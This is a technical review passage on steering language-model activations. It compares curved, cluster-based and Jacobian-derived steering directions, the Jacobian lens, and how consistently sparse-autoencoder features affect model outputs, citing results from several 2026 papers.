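Raval and colleagues also argue that activation space is curved. They trained a group of variational autoencoders on the activations for each of four behaviours. Each consists of an encoder, which compresses an activation into a short code z, and a decoder, which maps the code back to an activation. The decoder's Jacobian J(z) gives the distance that the activation moves for a small step in the code, so the length of a path through code space is

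L = ∫ √(żᵀ G(z) ż) dt, with G(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z),

where ż is the rate of change of the code along the path. The full method also averages G over the decoders and increases distances where the decoders are uncertain. The distortion ratio is the length of the shortest such path between two codes divided by the straight-line distance between the codes. Raval and colleagues estimated it from 500 random pairs for each behaviour. They found many ratios well above 1, with different distributions for different behaviours, and took this as evidence against a linear geometry.

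However, the path length is measured in activation space and the straight-line distance in code space, so the two are in different units. If a decoder multiplies every code by 5, the ratio is 5 for every pair, even though the space is flat. The ratio did rise with curvature on artificial spheres, but a high value could also reflect the decoder's scale or uncertainty. Dividing the path length by the straight-line distance between the two decoded activations would remove the problem of scale. Even a reliable measurement of curvature wouldn't show that a direction changes its meaning. A circle is curved, for example, but the projection onto a fixed direction has the same meaning at every point on it.

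### Does a curved path steer better?

Raval and colleagues then compared ordinary steering with a method that allows for curved structure. The method maps activations into a space of about 20 coordinates, takes a step in a fixed direction there, and maps the result back. In the original activation space, the direction and length of the push then depend on where the activation started. This should help if different regions need different pushes.

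The table gives the percentage-point increase in the probability of the matching answer for the four behaviours, and the increase in a language model's rating out of 100 for the four traits.

| Behaviour or trait | Llama, curved | Llama, fixed vector | Phi, curved | Phi, fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
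| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

Curved steering did better on four of the eight in Llama and on six in Phi. It did slightly worse than the fixed vector on corrigibility in Llama. That result is the most informative, because this is the case where the cluster vectors lay far from the global one. If the global vector were a poor compromise between regions, a method that adapts to the region should have a clear advantage there.

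The gains in Llama may come more from the length of the curved pushes than from their direction. Raval and colleagues measured whether curved steering made longer pushes on examples whose two answers were farther apart in activation space. The rank correlation was 0.54 for self-awareness, 0.43 for power-seeking and 0.38 for wealth-seeking, the three behaviours on which curved steering clearly improved. It was −0.42 for corrigibility and between −0.002 and 0.14 for the traits, where curved steering mostly did worse or made little difference. Raval and colleagues suggest using this correlation to decide which method to apply. Eight cases are too few to establish the cause, and the same figures don't easily explain the large gain on corrigibility in Phi. Researchers could separate the effects of length and direction by keeping the global direction and copying only the lengths of the curved pushes.

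### Choosing a vector for each input

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the other direct test, and it uses six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The method works on the outputs of the attention heads whose activations best distinguish examples with and without the target property. It divides each head's positive and negative activations into the same number of clusters, between two and six. It then pairs each negative cluster with a positive one so that the resulting directions are as similar to each other as possible. For each new activation, the nearest-cluster version finds the closest cluster and applies the direction from its pair. Another version ignores distance and applies the direction best aligned with the activation.

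The closest comparison is Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which also steers selected heads but uses one fixed vector for each head. The main benchmark was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Other language models judged the answers, and the score is the share judged true multiplied by the share judged informative. The table gives the best score for each method.

| Model | No steering | Fixed vectors (ITI) | Nearest cluster | Best-aligned direction |
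|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.815 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.841 | 0.833 |
| Llama3 8B | 0.689 | 0.711 | 0.747 | 0.815 |
| Gemma2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.795 | 0.749 |
| Gemma2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.529 | 0.572 |

The nearest-cluster version beat the fixed vectors on all six models, by 0.025 to 0.066 on five of them and by 0.218 on Llama2. These scores use the settings that did best on the test questions, which favours the cluster methods because they have an extra setting to adjust. But the results hardly changed when Wang and colleagues chose the settings by cross-validation. With those settings, the average improvement over no steering was 28.5% for the nearest cluster, 34.2% for the best-aligned direction and 16.2% for ITI.

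The nearest-cluster version also did better than ITI on three other tasks in Llama3 8B. It turned left-leaning opinions into right-leaning ones 46% of the time, compared with 37% for ITI. On prompts designed to elicit toxic text, 85% of its responses were safe, compared with 79% for ITI. Its average gain in a game about sharing money was only slightly larger. CAA, which adds one fixed vector at a single layer, nearly matched the nearest-cluster version on political opinions (45.6% compared with 46.2%) and beat it on TruthfulQA in Llama2, scoring 0.780. One fixed vector can therefore do as well as a choice among several if researchers apply it at a different place in the model.

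### Why the gains do not establish regional directions

Wang and colleagues tested two variations that let the direction depend more freely on the input. The first dropped the pairing of positive and negative clusters and subtracted the nearest negative cluster from the nearest positive one. It scored lower than the nearest-cluster version on all six models, by 0.033 on average. The second also let each head have different numbers of positive and negative clusters, and it did even worse. In cross-validation, the second variation scored below ITI on four models, equalled it on one and beat it only on Llama2.

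The method worked best when it kept the directions similar to each other. If each region needed its own direction, we might expect the freer choices to have done better. Wang and colleagues regard the pairing as regularisation that protects the method from noisy clusters. That is plausible, but it also means the results don't support large differences in direction between regions. The version that chose by alignment and ignored distance had the higher average score, which is further reason to doubt that proximity to a cluster is what matters.

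On the two Llama models, the gains came from more informative answers, not more truthful ones. Compared with ITI, the nearest-cluster version lowered Llama2's rate of true answers from 95.7% to 92.4% but raised its rate of informative answers from 54.9% to 80.3%. Much of the difference came from refusals such as "I have no comment", which the judge scores as true. In cross-validation, refusals made up 31% of answers under ITI and 14% under the nearest-cluster version.

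Wang and colleagues suggest that truthfulness is a collection of modes, including confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, and that one average vector can push the model into the mode it produces most easily. This is close to the explanation that the behaviour is several properties. "Gives a correct answer" and "declines to answer" could each have one direction everywhere, and a vector that averages them would still cause unwanted refusals. "Truth" may also cover more than one property, since some truth directions worked better within one domain than a general direction did.

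Wang and colleagues' plots also show cluster-specific pushes spreading the negative activations over more of the area the positive ones occupy. But moving several clusters to several targets will usually cover more of that area than moving everything by one vector, whether or not the clusters correspond to real regions. A more informative control would keep the same set of directions and choose among them at random. If random choices worked as well, the benefit would come from the variety of directions rather than from matching them to the input. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Raval and colleagues report such a control.

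### An experiment that would isolate the region

Researchers could separate these explanations by applying the vector from each cluster to inputs from every cluster:

1. Divide the questions into clusters, with equal numbers of A and B answers in each, and set aside half of every cluster for testing.
2. Compute one vector from the training half of each cluster, one from all the training questions, and several from random groups of the same size as the clusters. Scale all the vectors to the same length.
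3. Apply every vector to the test questions in every cluster, at several strengths, and record the effect on each question.

If a cluster's own vector works better on that cluster's questions than the global vector, vectors from random groups and vectors from other clusters, the behaviour's direction depends on the region. If vectors from random groups vary as much as the cluster vectors, the variation is noise. If small pushes along the global vector have the intended effect even on questions where large ones backfire, the problem is step size. To test whether the behaviour is really several properties, the researchers would also have to label the questions by what they ask and repeat the comparison within each label.

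A cluster's own vector might also fail, even at the smallest strength. This would happen in the two-neuron network, where adding the same vector had opposite effects in two contexts. Splitting the data by context can't reveal the problem, because a difference in means uses only the activations at one layer, not how later layers respond when those activations change. To find the vector that works in each context, researchers have to measure how the output changes with the activation.

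## The most effective direction for one concept, computed context by context

For small pushes, the Jacobian at an activation predicts how the output will change. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) used Jacobians to compute the direction that best promotes a concept in each context, and found that this direction differed widely between contexts. This is evidence against the same-effect claim, but some of the variation comes from how they define a concept and its best direction.

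### How a push changes the probability of a concept

Shafran and Geva represent each concept by a list of words that express it. For refusal, the list should include "cannot" and "won't". They measure how strongly the model expresses the concept by adding up the probabilities it gives to the listed words as the next token.

Suppose we push an activation by a small vector v. If J is the Jacobian from the activation to the logits, each token's logit changes by roughly the matching entry of Jv. The softmax turns these changes into changes in probability. If p_i is the probability of token i and Δz_i is the change in its logit, then

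Δp_i ≈ p_i (Δz_i − m), where m = Σ p_j Δz_j.

A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than m, the average change weighted by probability. Let r_i be 1 for tokens on the concept's list and 0 for all others. The total change in the concept's probability is

Σ r_i Δp_i ≈ Σ p_i r_i (Δz_i − m) = Cov_p(r, Jv).

This is the covariance between being on the list and the change in logit, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

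effect ≈ σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv).

Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity, σ_p(Jv), measures how much the push changes the output. A push that raises every logit equally has zero capacity, because the probabilities stay the same. Responsiveness, σ_p(r), measures how easily the concept can be promoted in this context. It equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the listed words, so it is highest at P = 50% and close to zero when the words are almost impossible or almost certain. Alignment, Corr_p(r, Jv), measures how well the push favours the listed words over others. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is the only factor that can make the effect negative.

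### An example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary is "green", "blue" and "red", and only "green" is on the concept's list. The table shows the effect per unit of push in four cases.

| Case | Probabilities of green, blue, red | Changes in logits | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Effect on probability of green | Effect on log-odds of green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective push | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.83 | +0.26 | +1.63 |
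| Low capacity | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.83 | +0.026 | +0.16 |
| Low responsiveness | 0.01, 0.49, 0.50 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.29 | +0.015 | +1.51 |
| Negative alignment | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 1, 4, 0 | 1.74 | 0.40 | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.50 |

These are rates for very small pushes. For a push of 0.1, the rate in the first row gives a rise of 0.026, and the exact softmax calculation gives 0.027. In the last row, the push raises the logit of "green" but makes the word less likely, because it raises that of "blue" by much more.

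When "green" is unlikely, the same changes in logits have about a seventeenth of the effect on its probability. But the effect on its log-odds is nearly the same (1.51 compared with 1.63), so low responsiveness alone is not evidence that a direction works differently in that context. The three factors are not independent, because all of them use the token probabilities as weights. Making "green" unlikely also lowered capacity and alignment, even though the push changed every logit by the same amount.

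### The formula for the locally best direction

Shafran and Geva compute the best direction at an activation h as

v*(h) ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹ Jᵀ F r, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ and G = JᵀFJ.

The product F r gives the rate at which the concept's probability rises with each token's logit. In the first row of the table, these rates are 0.16 for "green", −0.06 for "blue" and −0.10 for "red". Multiplying them by Jᵀ gives the gradient with respect to the activation, which is the direction that raises the concept's probability fastest per unit of distance.

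The matrix G describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. The capacity of any push v is √(vᵀGv), so multiplying by the inverse of G shifts weight from directions that change the output a lot to those that change it little. The term λI, with λ = 0.0001, keeps the inverse numerically stable. Apart from the effect of this small term, v* is the direction with the highest alignment. It makes the concept more likely with the least change to the rest of the output, but it may need a much longer push than the gradient.

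### Fifty concepts in four models

The 50 concepts include expressions of trust and geographic locations. Shafran and Geva had a language model complete 304 short openings, such as "The main takeaway is", once for each concept and once neutrally. A concept's word list contains every token that appeared in its training completions but never in the neutral ones. Shafran and Geva tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B at five depths, from about 20% to 95% of the way through each model.

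The comparison of locally best directions used eight neutral contexts for each concept and up to 16 token positions in each context. In early layers, the directions for one concept were nearly orthogonal across contexts. They became more similar in later layers, where they also resembled each other more than directions for different concepts did. But in most of the models, the average cosine similarity between directions for the same concept stayed below 0.2.

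Two directions can differ and still have the same effect, so Shafran and Geva also tested how well directions transfer between contexts. They measured the alignment of one context's best direction in a second context, then divided it by the alignment of the second context's own best direction. A ratio of 1 would mean that both directions worked equally well in the second context. The ratio averaged below 0.1 in early layers and at most 0.4 in later ones.

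The directions with high capacity also depended on the context. Shafran and Geva measured how many directions account for most of the output's sensitivity, using

(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²,

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of G, its sensitivities along a set of perpendicular directions. If ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the result is 10. The medians ranged from 23 in Qwen to 47 in Llama, about 1% of the dimensions of activation space. A randomly chosen push therefore has little effect on the output, and a probe's direction can too, if it lies mostly outside this small subspace.

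Context also limited which tokens a push could make more likely. While the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the increase in probability went to tokens that had already been among the most likely 2.5%. This was true of both random and fitted directions. The restriction is fairly loose, since 2.5% of Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 3,200 tokens, which probably include most of the words that could plausibly come next.

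### When the same direction suppresses its concept

The transfer test used locally best directions, but researchers usually steer with one fixed direction. Shafran and Geva tested fixed directions on 16,000 passages of web text. For each concept, they computed a difference in means from the positive and neutral completions. They added it at one of the last eight tokens of a passage and measured the change in the concept's probability at the last token.

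They then compared cases in the top and bottom quarter for each factor. When the other two factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, the same direction could make the concept less likely.

Much of this follows from the formula. The effect of a small push is the product of the three factors, so selecting cases where one factor is small also selects cases with small effects. The experiment does show that the formula still works for pushes of ordinary size. The reversal also shows that a concept's difference in means sometimes points away from the words that express the concept, as some steering vectors do on individual questions. This is informative because the formula doesn't require a fitted direction to have negative alignment anywhere.

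Shafran and Geva give a simple example with the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They added the difference-in-means direction for green at each position in turn and measured the probability that the next word would be "green". The last position had the highest capacity, but the direction's alignment there was only 0.14. At the word "green", seven positions earlier, its alignment was 0.88. The predicted effect was 3.2 times larger at the earlier position. (Responsiveness was the same throughout, because the output position never changed.)

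The direction could represent the same concept at both positions and still affect the logits differently. A change along it at the last token passes through all the remaining layers at that position, while the same change at the earlier word can reach the answer only through attention heads that copy information forward. Similarly, the feature in the two-neuron network kept one meaning while the effect of raising it reversed.

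### Other reasons the best direction could vary

One reason is that the words a direction mainly promotes can change with the context, even when the word list is fixed. The covariance weights each token by its probability, so the best direction mainly promotes the listed words that are already plausible. After "I", the easiest refusal word to promote might be "cannot", and after "the request was" it might be "denied". The directions for these two words could differ even if the model represents refusal the same way in both sentences.

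The lists probably also contain irrelevant words. The neutral training set has only 243 one-sentence completions, so many ordinary words will be missing from it by chance, and any of these that appear in a concept's completions go on that concept's list. In a neutral context where real concept words are very unlikely, these irrelevant words could strongly influence the best direction. Repeating the comparison with one unambiguous word for each concept would remove both problems.

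The formula can also exaggerate differences between contexts. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the output is 100 times more sensitive to the first, with capacities of 1 and 0.01. A unit push along the first coordinate raises the concept's probability by 0.2 in both contexts. A unit push along the second raises it by 0.002 in the first context and lowers it by 0.002 in the second. If the two coordinates affect the logits in uncorrelated ways, the formula with λ = 0.0001 gives (0.2, 10) in the first context and (0.2, −10) in the second.

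These directions have a cosine of −0.999, and each keeps only a third of the best alignment in the other context. But the fixed direction (1, 0) raises the concept's probability equally in both contexts and keeps 75% of the best alignment. So a fixed direction can work well everywhere even when the locally best directions have low cosines with each other and transfer poorly.

The problem may be milder in real models. Shafran and Geva solved for each direction approximately, using at most 32 steps of an iterative method, which probably limits the weight on directions of very low capacity. Comparing both the gradients and the best-aligned directions across contexts would show how much of the variation comes from the inverse of G.

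### Fixed directions that steer better

Shafran and Geva also constructed directions that don't change with the context. They averaged G over all the training examples for a concept and kept the 128 directions with the highest average sensitivity. They then trained a linear probe whose weights were restricted to the span of those 128 directions. The result, which they call a causal probe, is a single direction for each concept and layer.

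To test it, they added each direction at every step while the model continued 16 neutral openings. A language model rated how fluent the text was and how clearly it expressed the concept, and they combined the two ratings into one score. The table gives the median improvement over ordinary probes.

| Model | Improvement in steering score |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 118% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% |
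| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% |

The causal probes detected concepts almost as well as ordinary ones, with a median accuracy of 90.4% compared with 93.8%. So an ordinary probe can steer badly because much of its direction has little effect on the output, and researchers can correct this without computing a new direction for each context. But causal probes often did no better than differences in means, so the large percentages partly reflect how poorly ordinary probes steer. The scores are also averages over 16 openings, so they could hide openings where steering backfired.

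Choosing where to add the direction also helped. At each step of generation, Shafran and Geva predicted the effect of a concept's direction at every position in the text and added it only at the quarter of positions with the highest predicted effect. This worked better than adding it at an equal number of random positions in 19 of 20 settings, by 44% on average. Since the direction was the same in both cases, the positions where it fails are predictable enough to avoid.

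They compared causal probes with ordinary probes, differences in means and another method that learns a single direction, but they did not steer with a direction recomputed for each context. If concepts need different directions in different contexts, such steering should clearly beat the best fixed direction.

### Averaging Jacobians over contexts

Another line of work looks for directions whose effects survive averaging. Shafran and Geva cite a 2024 example by Hernandez and co-workers. In July 2026, Gurnee and co-workers introduced another method of this kind in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, this work from Anthropic averages the Jacobian between a middle layer and the last one over many prompts and positions, including effects on later tokens. The result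 is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary,

v_t = J̄ᵀ u_t,

where J̄ is the average Jacobian and u_t is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, explain why this is the best direction on average. If we ignore changes in the final normalisation, a small push δ changes the token's score by an average of v_t·δ. For a push of a given length, this is largest when δ points along v_t.

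According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Gurnee and co-workers added these directions to activations, removed them, and swapped one token's direction for another's. The edits had strong effects across a continuous band of middle layers. Murphy and Brostow moved directions between models. They took the direction for "elephant" minus the one for "dog" from Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into the activation space of Qwen3-VL-2B, which also takes images. Adding it to the part of the activations that represents a photo of a dog changed the model's answer from "dog" to "elephant". This is a selected example, but it shows that an average direction can work outside the contexts used to compute it.

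These results are compatible with the low similarities that Shafran and Geva found. If the best directions in any two contexts have a cosine of 0.2, each can be treated as the sum of a shared part of length √0.2 ≈ 0.45 and a perpendicular, context-specific part of length 0.89. Averaging over many contexts cancels most of the context-specific parts and leaves the shared one. The average then has a cosine of about 0.45 with the best direction in a new context, more than twice the cosine between the best directions in any two contexts. Shafran and Geva transferred directions from one context at a time, so their test couldn't detect this shared part.

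The two methods also measure different things. The J-lens averages the gradient of a single token's score before the softmax, so changes in which listed words are likely don't affect it. And it doesn't multiply by the inverse of G. Either difference could make its directions look more consistent.

### What the average leaves out

Averaging favours consistent directions by design. Ostrow and colleagues show this by writing the size of the average response to a unit push v as a product,

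‖J̄v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v).

Here a(v) is the average size of the response, and ρ_τ(v) and ρ_c(v) measure how consistent the response is across later tokens and across contexts. Both measures run from 0 to 1. If a push along v changes the output by the same vector in two contexts, ρ_c is 1. If the two changes are equally large but perpendicular, ρ_c is 0.71, and if they are equally large but opposite, ρ_c is 0 because they cancel in the average. The success of the J-lens therefore shows that some directions have consistent effects, but not how common those directions are.

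An average Jacobian may also resemble none of the Jacobians that went into it. Ostrow and colleagues compared the average with the individual Jacobians in four open models and found that its pattern of sensitivities was clearly different. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a few directions account for most of the average Jacobian's effect. Different contexts may use the same few directions, or their effects along other directions may cancel out in the average.

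The result also depends on which contexts are averaged. *Sparse Readout Prism* shows that two lenses fitted on different collections of text can give different tokens for the same activation. Attempts to replicate the J-lens have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, while *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that applying the unembedding directly to the activations identified the correct answer better than the J-lens did in all 11 layers tested. The failed replication averaged over 30 sequences, and then 150, compared with about 1,000 in the original work. GPT-2 is also a much older and weaker model than Qwen 3.6, so it may have fewer consistent directions.

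J-lens readings are often noisy in early layers, which fits the nearly orthogonal directions Shafran and Geva found there. But Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, got clearer readings from the same models by changing only how they calculate the derivatives. So some of the variation in early layers may come from exact local derivatives, which can change sharply between nearby activations, rather than from a change in what the directions represent.

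A direction can have a strong effect on average and the opposite effect in some contexts. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that the instruction "today is opposite day", for example, could change how the model processes a direction. If such instructions are rare in the text used to fit the J-lens, they will hardly affect the average, and the direction could still fail whenever one appears.

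## Sparse autoencoder features whose effects change with context

An SAE feature has one direction by construction, called its decoder direction, whereas researchers have to recompute the locally best direction for a concept in every context. Removing the feature subtracts its decoder direction, scaled by the feature's strength, from the SAE's reconstruction. If the strength is 2 in one context and 5 in another, the second change is 2.5 times as large, but both changes point the same way.

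People who use SAEs often expect a feature's effect on the model's output to be just as consistent. Removing a feature labelled "France", for example, should change the model's predictions in much the same way wherever the feature is active. This is the same-effect claim applied to SAE features. Even a feature that covers only part of a curve could satisfy the claim if it had the same effect wherever it fired. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested the claim on thousands of features in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* and found that very few satisfy it.

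### Measuring the effect of a removal

SAE reconstruction error complicates measuring the effect of removing a feature. Suppose the activation is (2.0, 1.0), the SAE reconstructs it as (1.9, 1.2), and the feature contributes (0.5, 0) to the reconstruction. Removing the feature leaves (1.4, 1.2). This differs from the original activation by (−0.6, 0.2), which includes both the removal and the SAE's error. Subtracting the full reconstruction instead gives (−0.5, 0), the effect of the removal alone.

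Hoang and colleagues therefore run the model's later layers twice, once on the full reconstruction and once on the reconstruction without the feature, and subtract one set of logits from the other. The result is a vector with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. They repeat this in up to 64 contexts to get a cloud of vectors for each feature, and scale every vector to length 1 so that only its direction matters. Both runs start from a reconstruction, which the later layers were not trained on, so removing the feature from the model's own activation might have a somewhat different effect.

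### From one direction to no pattern

The simplest possibility is that all the effects point the same way, like a ray from the origin. The ray score measures this by the average cosine between the effects in different contexts:

ray score = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ v_i·v_k, summed over all i ≠ k,

where v_i is the scaled effect in context i and n is the number of contexts. For the three effects (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the cosines are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, so the ray score is 0.79. That is just below the 0.80 that Hoang and colleagues require. If the third effect were (−0.6, −0.8) instead, the cosines would be 0.8, −0.6 and −0.96, and the score would fall to −0.25. Yet the three effects would still lie close to a single line.

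A low ray score can thus hide other patterns, so the method tests for five patterns in a fixed order and keeps the first that fits. The table gives the main threshold for each.

| Pattern | What the effects have in common | Main threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ray | One direction | Ray score of at least 0.80 |
| Axis | One line, with effects pointing both ways along it | One dimension accounts for 80% of the effects, with at least 15% of contexts on each side |
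| Several modes | Two to four distinct directions | Ray score of at least 0.70 within each group |
| Low-dimensional span | A subspace of 2, 3, 4 or 8 dimensions | The subspace accounts for 90% of the effects |
| Variation around an average | An average direction, with deviations from it in 2 to 4 dimensions | Those dimensions account for 80% of the deviations |

If none of these fits, the method looks for a looser description. It labels the feature diffuse if the effects clearly spread over many dimensions, and undefined if no description fits.

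### Value-like and pointer-like features

Hoang and colleagues expected the pattern to depend on what a feature does. They borrowed two terms from programming, where a value is a piece of stored information and a pointer holds the location of a value. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, on content from the prompt.

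To find both kinds, they used Gemma-2-2B and three types of SAE (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka Batch TopK), each with about 65,000 features, trained on activations after layer 12. There were five tasks:

- **Literal Sequence Copying.** A random string of words appears twice, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time.
- **Word Content.** The prompt sets up arbitrary labels, for instance "find" for any list that contains "produce" and "smell", and the model has to label a new list.
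- **PrOntoQA.** The model has to complete invented rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin".
- **Token Translation.** The model follows a few worked examples to translate a new word. This task mixes the two kinds, because the prompt sets the format but the model has to know the translation.
- **RAVEL.** The model names the country that a city is in, using only what it learned in training.

For each of the first four tasks, they used 50,000 prompts that the model answered correctly. They selected features that were active at the last token in at least 90% of the prompts, whatever the answer, which left 4 to 78 features for each combination of task and SAE. For RAVEL, they used an optimisation method to search for the smallest set of features that could change the country in the model's answer without changing other facts about the city, such as its language. That set was far larger, with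 2,828 to 12,900 features depending on the SAE, and had no features in common with the sets from the other tasks.

A feature can be active on a task without contributing to it, so Hoang and colleagues also removed each set of features and measured the model's accuracy. Removing the nine TopK features for Word Content cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine control features that were active about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6%, averaged over 20 control sets. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing controls for every task and SAE, although the difference was sometimes small. For copying with the ReLU SAE, accuracy was 95.7% after removing the selected features and 98.3% after removing controls.

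This is strong evidence that the sets matter as groups, but it doesn't show what any single feature does. For example, a feature that marks the end of a prompt made of worked examples would also be active on nearly every prompt, and the model might depend on it too. "Pointer-like" is therefore a reasonable guess about what these features do, based on the tasks used to find them.

### Few features have one consistent effect

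The table gives the percentage of features with each pattern. It leaves out value-like features with fewer than eight usable contexts (45% of those selected). It counts a pointer-like feature once for each task it was selected for. The low-dimensional column combines the last two patterns in the earlier table with a few loosely one-dimensional cases.

| Features | SAE | Number | Ray | Axis or several modes | Low-dimensional | Diffuse | Undefined |
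|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like | ReLU | 135 | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 21.5% | 77.8% |
| Pointer-like | TopK | 50 | 2.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% |
| Pointer-like | Matryoshka | 54 | 3.7% | 0% | 1.9% | 48.1% | 46.3% |
| Value-like | ReLU | 7,715 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 61.7% |
| Value-like | TopK | 1,167 | 1.2% | 0.9% | 36.3% | 23.7% | 37.8% |
| Value-like | Matryoshka | 1,750 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 30.3% | 25.8% | 43.4% |

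Of the 239 pointer-like features, 159 were undefined, 74 were diffuse, 3 were rays and 3 had low-dimensional spans. Among the 10,632 value-like features, only 25 were rays. Hoang and colleagues caution against extending their conclusions to the undefined features. This caution is justified for the claim that pointer-like effects are diffuse, but the undefined features also failed the ray test, so they count as evidence against a single consistent effect.

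Hoang and colleagues also conclude that value-like features have more structured effects, because 19% of them had low-dimensional effects, compared with 1% of pointer-like features. The number of contexts may explain part of this difference. Eight vectors always fit in eight dimensions, so any feature with exactly eight contexts meets the 90% threshold for an eight-dimensional span. Even eight effects at right angles to each other, which have nothing in common, would pass the method's other published thresholds for a span. Many value-like features probably had few contexts, since almost half had fewer than eight. Pointer-like features were active on nearly every prompt, so they would usually have had the full 64. Comparing features with equal numbers of contexts would show how much of the difference remains.

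The study is also limited to one small model at one layer and to highly structured prompts. Its thresholds are conventions, so a feature with a ray score of 0.79 differs little from one with 0.80. However, the low frequency of rays is unlikely to depend on the exact cutoff, because an independent study using a different method also found low consistency in the same model.

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) added feature directions to activations instead of removing them. He selected 300 SAE features in each of four models and added each one to the last token of Wikipedia passages, including passages where the feature was inactive. He then measured the average cosine between a feature's effect in each context and its mean effect, ignoring the sign. The table gives the range of this average across groups of features in a follow-up test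 on new passages, along with the number of layers between where the direction was added and the output.

| Model | Layers after the push | Average cosine with the mean effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.80–0.88 |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 0.54–0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.21–0.22 |

A ray score of 0.80 over many contexts corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.89 with the mean direction, so even the Pythia features would typically fall just short of that score. The Gemma and Llama tests used 256 contexts. If the effects in those contexts were unrelated, their average cosine with their own mean would be only about 0.06. A feature's effects in Gemma and Llama therefore seem to share a small common part, but most of each effect is specific to its context.

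Consistency was much lower where more layers followed the push. We would expect this if the later layers' nonlinearities cause the variation, but the four models also differ in size and SAE type. Duan tried to predict which features would have consistent effects from statistics such as how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours'. The predictions worked in GPT-2 and Pythia, but in Gemma and Llama the features predicted to be more consistent were not significantly more consistent than the others.

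### A constant role with a changing effect

A pointer-like feature may keep one meaning even when its effect on output words varies. Hoang and colleagues point out that copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise different logits. Suppose a feature with strength p means "copy what came next", and later layers add p·w to the logits, where w is a vector that favours the word to be copied. Removing the feature changes the logits by −p·w. If three contexts involve three different words whose w vectors are at right angles, the ray score is 0, even though the feature does the same thing each time and removing it lowers the logit of the word to be copied by the same amount.

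The words a feature affects vary with context, but its effect on the correct answer is consistent. The effect on the correct answer is more relevant to whether the feature has kept its meaning, though the variation in words matters to someone who wants to promote a particular word by adding a fixed vector. The drop in Word Content accuracy when nine features were removed together suggests that removing them usually hurts the correct answer, whatever it is, but it doesn't show this for each feature separately.

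A direct test would be to remove one pointer-like feature at a time and record the change in the correct answer's logit relative to the other plausible answers. If this change is always negative and of similar size, the feature has a constant effect in terms of its role. If it is positive in half the contexts, either "copy what came next" is the wrong description or the feature's role changes. Researchers would have to define the role before looking at the effects, because they could always redefine it afterwards to fit the results. Hoang and colleagues don't report such a test.

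Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give evidence for a mechanism that could produce constant roles of this kind. They multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the weights of the unembedding and of the next layer's attention heads to predict what the feature would influence. Some features had predicted effects on a group of related output tokens, such as forms of the word "trust". Others had strong predicted effects on where a particular attention head would attend. A feature that directs attention to the word after an earlier match would have the same role in every prompt, but the output would depend on what that word was.

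Liu and Deng checked both predictions by removing features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a feature tied to output tokens changed the logit of its main token more than removing a matched control did in 88% to 100% of pairs. Removing a feature predicted to direct a head's attention changed that head's attention more than removing a control did in 93% to 100% of pairs, typically at least 43 times as much. These results show that some features mainly affect attention, but not that they do so consistently, because Liu and Deng tested each feature only on the prompt that activated it most.

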